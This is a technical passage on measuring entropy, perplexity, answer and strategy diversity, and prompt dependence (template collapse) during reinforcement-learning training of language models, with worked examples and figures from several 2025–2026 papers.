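The choice between pooling all tokens and averaging within each response affects perplexity even more than entropy, because the exponential magnifies differences. For example, if a garbled response has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 2.0 nats and a sound response has 900 tokens with an average of 0.5, pooling the tokens gives a mean of 0.65 nats and a perplexity of about 1.9. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 1.25 nats and a perplexity of about 3.5.

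- Pooling the tokens gives an average of 0.65 nats and a perplexity of 1.9.
- Averaging the two response means gives 1.25 nats and a perplexity of 3.5.
- Averaging the two responses' perplexities gives 4.5.

Pooling can hide short garbled responses, while the other two averages let a few of them dominate the curve. Whichever average a team chooses, it should use the same one for entropy before subtracting it.

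Even then, the subtraction is only approximate if the code divides each response's total by its own length, as Mei and colleagues' formula does. The length depends on which tokens the policy sampled, so a surprising token that ends a response early gets extra weight. Computing the divergence at each position from both models' full distributions avoids this problem but requires keeping more data.

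### Separating correct and incorrect rollouts

The average also doesn't show where the surprise comes from. If half of the rollouts are correct and the average surprise rises from 0.60 to 0.80 nats, the increase could come from the correct rollouts, the incorrect ones, or both.

| | Correct rollouts | Incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| After, if unusual methods succeed | 0.95 | 0.65 |
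| After, if the added variation fails | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The second row suggests that the policy has found solutions that the reference model rarely generates. The third row looks more like noise, although failed attempts at a new method would look the same. Comparing rollouts for the same prompt is fairer because it removes differences in difficulty.

Junk after a correct answer would also raise the surprise of correct rollouts, so the split between correct and incorrect rollouts should include the upper quantiles of surprise. A rise from 0.55 to 0.95 nats is evidence of useful exploration if few tokens exceed 15 nats, but not if the rise comes from 20-nat tokens.

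Subtracting entropy from the average surprise no longer gives the KL divergence within either group. The identity holds only when we average over everything the policy samples, and correct rollouts are a selected subset. The difference is still useful for comparing checkpoints, but it can be negative even when the code has no bugs.

### Scoring fixed text under the policy

Several papers measure perplexity in the opposite direction, using the policy to score text it didn't write. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measures the perplexity of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a long reinforcement-learning run, and under the base model from which that run started. It groups the questions by which of these two models answered correctly at least once in a large number of attempts. These are the results on OlympiadBench,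 a set of competition problems, with the paper's question counts for ProRL.

| Solved by | Questions | DeepSeek-R1's text: base → ProRL | Sonnet 4's text: base → ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 26 | 1.17 → 1.25 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| ProRL only | 3 | 1.41 → 1.28 | 1.65 → 1.38 |
| Neither | 46 | 1.62 → 1.94 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

Training made the outside solutions less likely on questions that ProRL could not solve, and more likely on the few that only ProRL solved. The largest change was on AIME 2024, where the perplexity of Sonnet 4's text rose from 8.76 to 14.91 on questions that neither model solved, but by the paper's counts there were only two such questions. DeepSeek-R1's text was much more predictable throughout, probably because the base model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

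These figures measure how likely the policy is to write someone else's solution, so they are not reference perplexities and don't measure whether the policy's own outputs have become strange. The advantage of scoring a fixed text under both models is that its writer's entropy contributes equally to both scores, so the difference in log-perplexity depends only on how far each model is from the writer. On those two AIME questions, ProRL was about 0.53 nats per token further from Sonnet 4 than the base model was.

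The disadvantage is that a small leak barely changes the perplexity of fixed text. If a policy moves 1% of its probability from sensible tokens to junk, each sensible token's surprise rises by −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, and the text's perplexity rises by 1%. In the earlier example, the same leak raised reference perplexity by 22%, from 1.82 to 2.23.

Scoring in this direction can reveal broader damage. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) scored benchmark text at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150 with models trained to produce wrong answers. The perplexity of the full text rose for Llama, OLMo and Qwen2.5-Math models, which the paper interprets as a loss of general language-modelling ability. On MATH-500, a benchmark the paper considers contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math, the perplexity of the answers alone fell for that model. Because the answers can become easier to predict while the rest of the text becomes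 harder, it is worth scoring the two separately.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* scored the policy's responses under the base model and the base model's responses under the policy, using the same runs. The policy's new responses became more likely under the base model, while the base model's original responses, correct or not, became less likely under the policy. A policy that narrows to a few solutions would produce this pattern. For example, if the base model chooses algebra 90% of the time and the policy 99.9%, the policy's choices have a perplexity of 1.11 under the base model, compared with 1.38 for the base model's own choices. The base model's choices have a perplexity of 2.00 under the policy, because one in ten of them is geometry, which the policy chooses only 0.1% of the time. A small leak instead makes the policy's text more perplexing under the base model and barely changes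 the perplexity of the base model's text under the policy.

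## Measuring diversity of answers and solution strategies

The reference model scores one rollout at a time, so its scores can't show whether two unusual rollouts try different methods or the same one. To find out, an engineer has to sample several rollouts for the same prompt and compare them. Final answers are the easiest to compare because the checker already extracts them. Comparing methods takes more work but comes closer to measuring exploration.

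### Answer entropy

Let pⱼ be the share of a prompt's rollouts that end in answer j. The answer entropy is

−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Suppose 24 of 32 rollouts give the correct answer and two wrong answers appear four times each. The answer entropy is 0.74 nats. If only 8 rollouts are correct and the other 24 all give different wrong answers, the entropy is four times as high, at 2.95 nats, but accuracy has fallen from 75% to 25%.

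Splitting the entropy by correctness shows where the increase comes from. If a problem has one correct answer and a share a of the rollouts reach it,

answer entropy = h(a) + (1 − a) × entropy among the wrong answers

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is the entropy of being right or wrong. In both cases above, h(a) is 0.56 nats. The whole difference comes from the wrong answers, whose own entropy rises from 0.69 to 3.18 nats.

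Answer entropy doesn't measure the variety of strategies among correct rollouts, because they all end in the same answer. If 16 rollouts solve the problem with algebra and the other 16 with geometry, the answer entropy is zero.

Answer entropy can rise because a policy is improving. A policy that gives the same wrong answer in all 32 rollouts has an answer entropy of zero, and if 8 of those rollouts become correct, it rises to 0.56 nats. If the policy keeps improving, answer entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when half the rollouts are correct and then falls back towards zero. Plotting accuracy and the entropy among wrong answers as separate curves distinguishes this kind of rise from one caused by more varied wrong answers.

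Answer entropy can't exceed 3.47 nats (ln 32) with 32 rollouts or 2.08 nats (ln 8) with 8, so only measurements with equal numbers of rollouts are comparable. Answer entropy also depends on how incomplete responses are counted. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues give every incomplete response the same label and count that label as one answer. Under this rule, 8 correct and 24 incomplete rollouts have the same answer entropy as 24 correct and 8 incomplete ones, so the share of incomplete responses should be plotted separately.

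### Higher token entropy with more concentrated answers

Wu and colleagues used these measures to compare trained models with the models they started from. These averages are from five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 responses sampled per question at a temperature of 0.6.

| Starting model → trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → ProRL | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
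| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell for every trained model on every benchmark, but token entropy rose for two models and fell for three. Token entropy and answer entropy can also rank models differently, even when the models have the same starting point. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B on all five benchmarks, but its answers varied more.

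Token entropy rose during successful training in both ProRL and DAPO-32B. The added randomness affected how the models reached an answer more than which answer they reached. It could reflect different methods that lead to the same result or just different wording, and answer entropy can't distinguish the two. Among ProRL's benchmarks, token entropy rose most on MATH-500 (from 0.42 to 0.54), where the model's answers agreed most, and least on AIME 2024 (from 0.45 to 0.47), where they agreed least. DAPO-32B's results don't follow this order, so the pattern may be specific to ProRL.

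The drop in answer entropy isn't evidence of lost exploration either, because higher accuracy lowers it even when the wrong answers stay equally varied. If the entropy among a single prompt's wrong answers stays at 2 nats, raising accuracy from 43% to 61% lowers the prompt's answer entropy from 1.82 to 1.45 nats.

### Semantic entropy

Two rollouts can differ in every sentence and still carry out the same plan. To avoid counting such rollouts as different, we can use semantic entropy. We sample several responses to one prompt, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. Answer entropy is the special case that groups responses by final answer.

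If eight of policy A's 16 rollouts use algebra and eight use geometry, grouping them by method gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the rollouts differ only in whether they use "so" or "thus", they all belong to one group and the entropy is zero.

Policy B's rollouts should also form one group if the judge ignores the stray tokens. But if stray tokens make four of the 16 rollouts unreadable and the judge puts each of those in its own group, the semantic entropy is 0.91 nats, higher than policy A's. It therefore makes sense to remove unreadable rollouts first and report their share separately.

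Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, also use the name semantic entropy, but for a calculation on short phrases. They extracted n-grams of length three to five from successful solutions, clustered them by meaning, and kept the 20% of clusters that appeared in the most solutions. These phrases, which they call strategic grams, tend to express a plan, such as "let's try a different approach". Their semantic entropy is the entropy of the frequency distribution of strategic grams in the policy's outputs.

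In the Qwen runs, this entropy rose steadily along with accuracy and response length. In a Llama run, it began to rise only later. The variety of calculation steps that followed a given strategic gram stayed about the same, so variety grew mainly in the planning phrases.

Semantic entropy and token entropy differed most clearly in MiMO-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Token entropy collapsed under both GRPO and HICRA, a method from the same paper that gives planning tokens a larger advantage. Semantic entropy stayed high and was higher under HICRA, which also reached better validation accuracy. Pass@8 on the training problems soon saturated, so it could not distinguish the two methods.

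When Wang and colleagues added an entropy bonus to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, token entropy rose, responses grew much longer, and validation accuracy stagnated. The resulting model scored 57.4 on MATH-500, compared with 77.6 for GRPO without the bonus and 55.6 for the model before training.

Planning tokens are too rare to affect the average token entropy much. Most of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but they made up fewer than 10% of that group. Rarity alone could explain these figures. For example, if 3% of all tokens were planning tokens and 60% of those had high entropy, planning tokens would make up only 6% of the high-entropy group.

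The correlation between semantic entropy and accuracy is weak evidence that one affects the other. Accuracy, response length and semantic entropy all tend to rise during a successful run, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Comparing HICRA with GRPO is more informative, but HICRA directly favours the phrases that the measure counts, and this alone could raise semantic entropy.

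Counting phrases also doesn't show whether rollouts differ from each other. If every rollout for a prompt uses the same four strategic grams once each, the entropy of the phrase frequencies is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, although all the rollouts follow one plan. If half the rollouts use only one phrase and half use only another, the entropy is 0.69 nats, although there are two plans. A fixed list also can't include phrases that the policy starts to use after the list is complete. Wang and colleagues found that removing a random 30% of their phrases left the shape of the curves unchanged, but that test doesn't cover new phrases.

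### Counting strategies with a trained classifier

A classifier that has learned to recognise whether two solutions take the same approach can compare whole rollouts. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use a 4-billion-parameter embedding model that other researchers fine-tuned for this task. It gives a similarity score to every pair of responses to a prompt. A clustering step then groups similar responses, and

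strategy diversity = number of clusters / number of responses

If 64 responses form six clusters, strategy diversity is 0.094.

Punjwani and Goldblum's training method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), uses one model as an explorer and another as a student. The explorer receives a bonus for correct solutions that are unlike earlier ones. The student learns from a filtered set of the explorer's correct solutions, then trains with ordinary correctness rewards. In the results for Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy is the mean over five mathematics benchmarks, and the other columns come from responses to AIME 2024.

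| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Strategy diversity | Answer entropy | Distinct share of 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 | 0.237 | 0.100 | 1.42 | 0.311 |
| DAPO, 300 steps | 45.6 | 0.251 | 0.096 | 1.37 | 0.308 |
| DAPO, 1,200 steps | 47.3 | 0.265 | 0.091 | 1.35 | 0.302 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 0.306 | 0.120 | 1.41 | 0.357 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 | 0.391 | 0.143 | 1.30 | 0.339 |

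Token entropy rose under both DAPO and ExpDis, but only ExpDis increased strategy diversity. DAPO raised token entropy by 12% over 1,200 steps while strategy diversity fell by 9%. Its accuracy improved, but by these measures its added entropy did not reflect a wider range of strategies. The multi-round ExpDis student had the highest strategy diversity and the lowest answer entropy, as we would expect from a policy that can reach the same answer in more ways.

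The decline under DAPO is small, and it comes from one model on 30 problems, without error bars. The clusters include wrong responses, so the number of clusters reflects failed approaches as well as successful ones.

The explorers show that a model's answers can become more varied mostly because its mistakes do. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the novelty bonus to every rollout, training became unstable because a model could earn it by writing novel garbage. They therefore restricted the bonus to correct rollouts, but when they raised its weight from 0.25 to 2, the explorer's average number of distinct answers per AIME problem still rose from 11.6 to 23.6. Each problem has only one right answer, so nearly all of these distinct answers were wrong. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO also raised the number of distinct answers, from 8.5 to 9.4, while average accuracy fell from 45.6 to 45.1.

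Training on correctness doesn't have to reduce the variety of methods. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised update that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Suppose the starting model solves a problem with algebra in 18% of rollouts and with geometry in 2%, and fails in the rest. If training triples the success rate to 60%, algebra accounts for 54% of rollouts and geometry for 6%. The split among correct solutions is still 90 to 10, even in the limit where the penalty vanishes. If the split changes in a real run, something other than this ideal reweighting must have changed it. For example, the policy may sample a rare method too seldom for training to reinforce it.

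### Effective entropy and its two ingredients

Effective entropy, the measure from *The Illusion of Diversity*, counts only responses that the checker accepts:

effective entropy = −Σₒ r(o) π(o) ln π(o)

Here π(o) is the probability of the complete response o, and r(o) is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. We estimate this quantity by summing the negative log-probabilities of each rollout's tokens, multiplying the sum by the rollout's reward, and averaging over the rollouts.

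An appendix to the paper acknowledges that effective entropy mixes the amount of correct probability with the diversity of correct responses. If Z is the total probability of a correct response, then

effective entropy = Z × (entropy among correct responses) − Z ln Z

A small example shows how the two ingredients can be confused.

| Probability of being correct | Equally likely correct responses | Effective entropy (nats) |
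|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 3.67 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1.94 |

Effective entropy more than doubles from the first row to the second, although the policy gains no new solutions. The policy in the last row has a tenth as many solutions as the one in the first, but its effective entropy is higher because it succeeds more often.

Effective entropy also counts noise inside correct responses. Suppose half of the 1,000-token rollouts from each of policies A and B are correct, and correctness doesn't depend on how many stray tokens a rollout contains. Effective entropy is then about 87 nats for A and 88 for B, half of each policy's total. If B's correct rollouts contain fewer stray tokens than its incorrect ones, its effective entropy will be lower, but any remaining stray tokens still raise it. Longer correct responses also raise effective entropy, because the log-probability is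 a sum over tokens.

The paper also tracks the ratio of effective entropy to the entropy of all responses, which should show whether randomness goes to correct solutions. This ratio equals

Z × (average surprise of correct rollouts) / (average surprise of all rollouts)

where a rollout's surprise is its negative log-probability under the policy. If correct and incorrect rollouts are equally surprising, the ratio is just accuracy. A rise in the ratio therefore needs comparing with the rise in accuracy before it counts as evidence about diversity.

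Checker errors distort effective entropy most on hard problems. If the checker wrongly rejects a share α of correct responses and wrongly accepts a share γ of incorrect ones, at rates that are otherwise constant, the expected measurement is

γ × (entropy of all responses) + (1 − α − γ) × effective entropy

For a policy with 173 nats of total entropy and 17.3 nats of effective entropy, a 5% false-acceptance rate raises the measured effective entropy to 25.1 nats, which is 45% too high.

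Validity-aware Entropy Policy Optimization (VEPO), the training method in *The Illusion of Diversity*, adds effective entropy to GRPO's objective. The added term further reinforces correct responses, and does so more strongly the less probable they are. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 50.6 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 58.9 to 61.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard entropy bonus instead, the averages were 48.7 and 59.2.

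A control version that reinforced every correct response more strongly, by the same amount, reached 49.2 and 59.9. So part of the gain comes from the stronger reinforcement, and the rest from favouring unlikely correct answers.

### Comparing strategies at equal numbers of correct solutions

A more accurate policy produces more correct rollouts, and a larger sample tends to contain more methods. Suppose a tenth of a policy's correct solutions use geometry. The chance that at least one uses it is 57% among eight correct solutions and 92% among 24. If accuracy triples, the policy could therefore seem to have discovered geometry even if it had been using it all along.

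*The Illusion of Diversity* avoids this by comparing the same number of correct solutions from each policy on every problem. The two policies are 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with GRPO and the other with VEPO, and each generated 32 responses to every MATH-500 problem. Both had at least eight correct responses on 441 of the 500 problems. For each of these, the team drew eight correct responses at random from each policy, removed the final answers, converted the reasoning to embeddings and clustered the embeddings. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results.

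| Measure per problem | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct clusters | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of the largest cluster | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The effective number of strategies is the exponential of the entropy over cluster shares. Eight solutions split evenly between two methods have an effective number of 2, while a seven-to-one split gives 1.46. This measure is useful alongside the cluster count because a single unusual solution raises it only a little.

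VEPO's gain was 0.37 clusters per problem (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). A second embedding model gave a gain of 0.31, and comparing only solutions of similar length gave 0.34, so neither the choice of embedding model nor longer reasoning explains most of the gain. This is good evidence that VEPO's policy used more strategies, although the gain is only about one extra cluster for every three problems.

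Requiring eight correct solutions from each policy excludes the hardest problems. On those, an engineer could instead compare equal numbers of incorrect rollouts from each policy and look for distinct approaches that make sense. Because the checker accepted none of these rollouts, the engineer would need to check their quality as well as count the clusters.

Flawed reasoning can also reach a correct answer. In a separate blinded check, 92.5% of GRPO's correct responses and 93.0% of VEPO's were logically sound. The similar rates make it unlikely that VEPO's additional clusters are mostly flawed arguments.

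### Hidden states and the limits of token probabilities

Some researchers measure diversity from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token. One reason is that another common token-level measure, average log-probability, gives the same information as token entropy. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* that one is the negative of the other.

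The expected log-probability of a token the policy samples is Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v), which is the negative of the token entropy. A log-probability curve that falls as entropy rises is therefore not independent evidence that the policy has become less certain.

Like the subtraction that gives the KL divergence, the equality holds only on average and only when the sampling settings match, so it is a useful test of the logging code. If the two curves differ by more than sampling error, the settings may not match, the rollouts may come from an older policy, or the engines may give different results.

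Huang and colleagues measure the spread of hidden states with effective rank. They stack a response's hidden states into a matrix, compute the matrix's singular values σⱼ, which measure how strongly the states extend in each independent direction, and divide them by their sum:

qⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ)

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one holds 90% of the total and the other 10%, it is 1.38.

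They also compute two measures of how effective rank changes as a response grows. At each point in the response, they subtract the average of the earlier ranks from the current rank. Effective rank velocity is the average of these differences, and effective rank acceleration measures whether the differences are growing.

Under GRPO, effective rank rose in a Qwen model and fell in a Llama model, although both improved. Incorrect responses often had higher effective rank and velocity than correct ones, possibly because they wandered between unrelated ideas. A rise in effective rank is therefore no more reliable a sign of useful exploration than a rise in token entropy. Acceleration is more promising because it was consistently higher for correct responses, but it measures how a single response develops rather than how rollouts differ from each other.

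Huang and colleagues also averaged the hidden states within each response and computed the effective rank of these averages across a validation set. The rank rose along with accuracy. Because each response in that set answers a different problem, the rank reflects differences between problems as well as between methods. To monitor strategies, it would make more sense to compute the rank over many rollouts for one prompt. Even then, the hidden states might differ because of topic, wording or noise rather than strategy, so a high rank is a reason to read or cluster the rollouts.

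### Thresholds, judge errors and cost

The number of clusters depends on how similar two solutions must be to count as one strategy. Suppose four solutions form two pairs, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 0.3 between the pairs.

| Largest distance within a cluster | Clusters | Entropy over clusters (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

An engineer could therefore report any of three results from the same text. *The Illusion of Diversity* chose its threshold using labels from human annotators who weren't shown which policy wrote which solution, and fixed it before comparing GRPO with VEPO. In monitoring, the threshold and the embedding model should likewise stay fixed for the whole run. Also plotting the count at a stricter and a looser threshold would show whether a trend depends on the threshold chosen.

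Two mathematical annotators judged whether 600 pairs of solutions used the same strategy. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a separate set of pairs, the clustering identified same-strategy pairs with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84, so it split about one in six pairs that belonged together. If eight solutions all use one method, they form 28 pairs, and at that recall the clustering would wrongly split between four and five of them. Absolute counts such as 2.31 clusters may therefore be too high.

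A comparison between two checkpoints is safer as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on both. Its mistakes may differ when entropy rises, because later rollouts use more varied wording or contain stray tokens. To check, an engineer can label a few dozen pairs from the later checkpoint and measure precision and recall again. It takes less work to paraphrase some solutions and check that the paraphrases stay in the same clusters as the originals. This kind of classifier can't detect when varied answers ignore the prompt, since it would also put unrelated essays in separate clusters.

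The compute needed for strategy clustering depends mainly on whether the judge processes solutions one at a time or in pairs. For 200 prompts with 32 rollouts each, an embedding model needs 6,400 forward passes, and comparing the embeddings then takes little compute. A language model that judges solutions in pairs would need to compare 496 pairs per prompt, or 99,200 in total. Sampling up to eight correct solutions per prompt reduces this to at most 28 pairs per prompt, or 5,600 in total. Answer entropy needs no additional model, so an engineer can compute it at every evaluation and save strategy clustering for occasional checkpoints and unexplained rises in token entropy.

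## Testing whether the reasoning still depends on the prompt

Strategy clustering compares rollouts for one prompt, so it can't show whether the policy produces the same mixture of responses for every prompt. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this repetition across prompts template collapse. For example, an agent solving puzzles might learn a stock of general remarks about looking carefully and planning ahead. Its rollouts for one puzzle would differ because each uses different remarks, but they would come from the same stock for every puzzle.

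### Splitting the entropy of the reasoning

Let X be the prompt and Z the reasoning that the policy writes in response. For an agent, X includes everything in its context before the current turn. A standard identity splits the total entropy of the reasoning in two:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning Z across all prompts, and H(Z | X) is the average entropy once the prompt X is known. The mutual information I(X; Z), or input dependence, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. Policy entropy is roughly H(Z | X) divided by the response length, so it doesn't measure input dependence.

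Suppose there are two equally common prompts and four possible openings, a to d, and the policy chooses evenly among the openings it uses.

| | Openings for prompt 1 | Openings for prompt 2 | Entropy given the prompt | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a, b | c, d | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| After | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Entropy given the prompt doubles, even though the policy produces no new text. The entire increase comes from openings that now appear regardless of the prompt.

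Wang and colleagues combine the two quantities into four regimes.

| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy given the prompt | Diverse reasoning: varied and specific to the prompt | Template collapse: varied but interchangeable between prompts |
| Low entropy given the prompt | Compressed reasoning: specific to the prompt, with little variety | Low-entropy collapse: nearly the same text for every prompt |

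A chart of policy entropy can separate the rows of this table but not the columns.

### Scoring each trace against every prompt

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a batch of P prompts with several reasoning traces each. The policy computes the log-likelihood of each trace after its own prompt, then after every other prompt in the batch. The score of a trace is

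ln p(trace | own prompt) − ln [average of p(trace | prompt) over all P prompts]

Here are invented log-likelihoods for three prompts with one 50-token trace each.

| Trace written for | After prompt 1 | After prompt 2 | After prompt 3 | Best match | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −40.0 | −46.0 | −47.0 | Prompt 1 | 1.10 |
| Prompt 2 | −48.0 | −41.0 | −42.0 | Prompt 2 | 0.78 |
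| Prompt 3 | −38.8 | −39.1 | −39.0 | Prompt 1 | −0.04 |

The trace for prompt 1 is about 400 times as likely after its own prompt as after prompt 2. The trace for prompt 3 is a template, almost equally likely after all three prompts.

Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that are more likely after their own prompt than after any other. In the example it is two in three, compared with one in three by chance, and the average score is 0.61 nats. Chance is 1.56% with 64 prompts, but it was 12.5% in Wang and colleagues' training batches, which had only 8. Entropy does not distinguish the template from the other traces, because its surprise after its own prompt is 39 nats, compared with 40 and 41 for the others.

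The score cannot exceed ln P (1.10 nats for three prompts and 2.08 for eight), because the average includes the trace's own prompt. Wang and colleagues also divide each score by the length of the trace, so halving the length can double the score without any change in input dependence. Retrieval accuracy avoids this problem, because dividing all of a trace's log-likelihoods by the same number leaves their order unchanged. To smooth the curve, Wang and colleagues divide the scores by a running standard deviation, and they use this version as the mutual-information measure in their main correlation.

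### Results from agent training

Most experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 updates, with each update using 8 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. The four main tasks were Countdown, mathematics questions and two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake. In Sokoban the agent must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, and in FrozenLake it must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. Wang and colleagues also used web search, WebShop and programming tasks. They compared GRPO, its variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate future reward.

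They then varied the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the selection of training prompts, and compared each measure with the success rate across the runs. The rank correlation was +0.39 for the mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. Squared, these figures mean that mutual information accounts for about 15% of the variation in success rank and entropy for at most 2%, so most of the variation remains unexplained. Some of the correlation for mutual information may come from the prompt selection, which raised both input dependence and success.

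Wang and colleagues report that retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate in an unfiltered run, but they don't say how many steps before. The plot in *RAGEN-v2*, a draft of the same paper, covers 200 steps, so the gap must be less than 200 steps.

Entropy spiked in this run while retrieval accuracy fell, even though the paper describes template collapse as invisible to entropy. An engineer watching entropy would have noticed a change, and the fall in retrieval accuracy would have been a reason to suspect noise.

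Response formatting and reasoning length were poor substitutes for measuring input dependence. Some runs with low input dependence still produced almost perfectly formatted responses. Reasoning became shorter in all eight settings that Wang and colleagues examined, including a filtered Sokoban run, even though filtering generally preserved input dependence. Reasoning can also shrink for other reasons. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a single-example run that rewarded bare final answers, in which the average response fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps.

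### When rewards barely differ

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a poor signal-to-noise ratio in the updates. The policy learns what suits a prompt from differences in reward between rollouts for that prompt. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the gradient from the task is limited by the spread of the rewards:

size of task gradient ≤ √(reward variance) × C

where C depends on how strongly the rollouts' log-probabilities respond to the model's weights. The KL penalty and entropy bonus don't depend on reward, so they keep acting when the rewards are nearly equal. The proposed explanation is that they then dominate the update and wear away the differences between prompts.

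To test this, the team sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. Under both PPO and GRPO, the task gradient grew with reward variance while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat.

The gradient sizes are harder to reconcile with the explanation. *RAGEN-v2* plots the task gradient on an axis that runs to 24 under PPO and 9 under GRPO, but the axis for the KL and entropy terms runs only to 0.1. According to the caption, substantial task gradients persist even when reward variance is near zero. Random variation in the task gradient may therefore cause more of the damage than the KL and entropy terms.

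The bound also doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's returns. Sokoban deducts 0.1 per action, so if half of a group fails after nine actions and half after ten, the returns are −0.9 and −1.0. GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a group split evenly between success and failure. An appendix to the paper shows that this normalisation amplifies noise when reward variance is low.

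Another appendix result fits the explanation poorly. Input dependence fell sharply in the baseline run but held steady in runs with entropy or KL regularisation, even though these terms are supposed to erase it. The KL result is easier to explain than the entropy result, because a policy that stays close to its original model should keep a similar input dependence.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that reward variance itself matters. They divided each batch of Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate policy on each quarter.

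| Training prompts | Success (%) | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence fell with each row down the table, and success roughly halved between the top and bottom rows, while entropy was nearly as high in the bottom row as in the top. With 512 validation prompts, the sampling error on each success rate is under 2 percentage points, so the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to be evaluation noise, though each row is a single training run.

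*RAGEN* (2025), an earlier paper on the same test environment, linked reward variance to instability. It describes an "Echo Trap" in agent training, in which reward variance drops suddenly and the gradient spikes. In *RAGEN-2*, training stops if reward variance stays below 10% of its early average for five consecutive updates.

### Filtering prompts by reward variance

*RAGEN-2* addresses this by training only on prompts whose rollouts earn clearly different rewards. At each update, a filter ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the filter keeps only the first two.

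In one Sokoban comparison, the filter kept an average of 3.2 out of 8 prompts, and success rose from 12.9% to 23.6%. Across the text-only models and algorithms, the average gain in peak success over the four main tasks ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The gain for GRPO is uncertain because the paper reports an average of 3.7 points, but its four task results average only 2.4. The draft also reports 3.7, but it lists a 2.3-point gain on FrozenLake instead of a 3.0-point loss, and its four results do average 3.7.

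Results from other filters on Sokoban show how far input dependence and success can diverge. Retrieval accuracy and entropy are from the step where success peaked.

| Filter | Peak success (%) | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.54 | 2.76 |
| Keep 90% of total reward variance | 38 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Keep prompts with at least 20% of the highest reward variance | 45 | 0.36 | 3.01 |
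| Select prompts by response length | 16 | 0.91 | 1.65 |

Of the four runs, the most successful had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the highest entropy, while the least successful had the highest retrieval accuracy. A rule that stopped runs for rising entropy and low input dependence would have stopped the best one. Input dependence is therefore evidence to weigh alongside success rates, and a low value doesn't prove that a run has failed.

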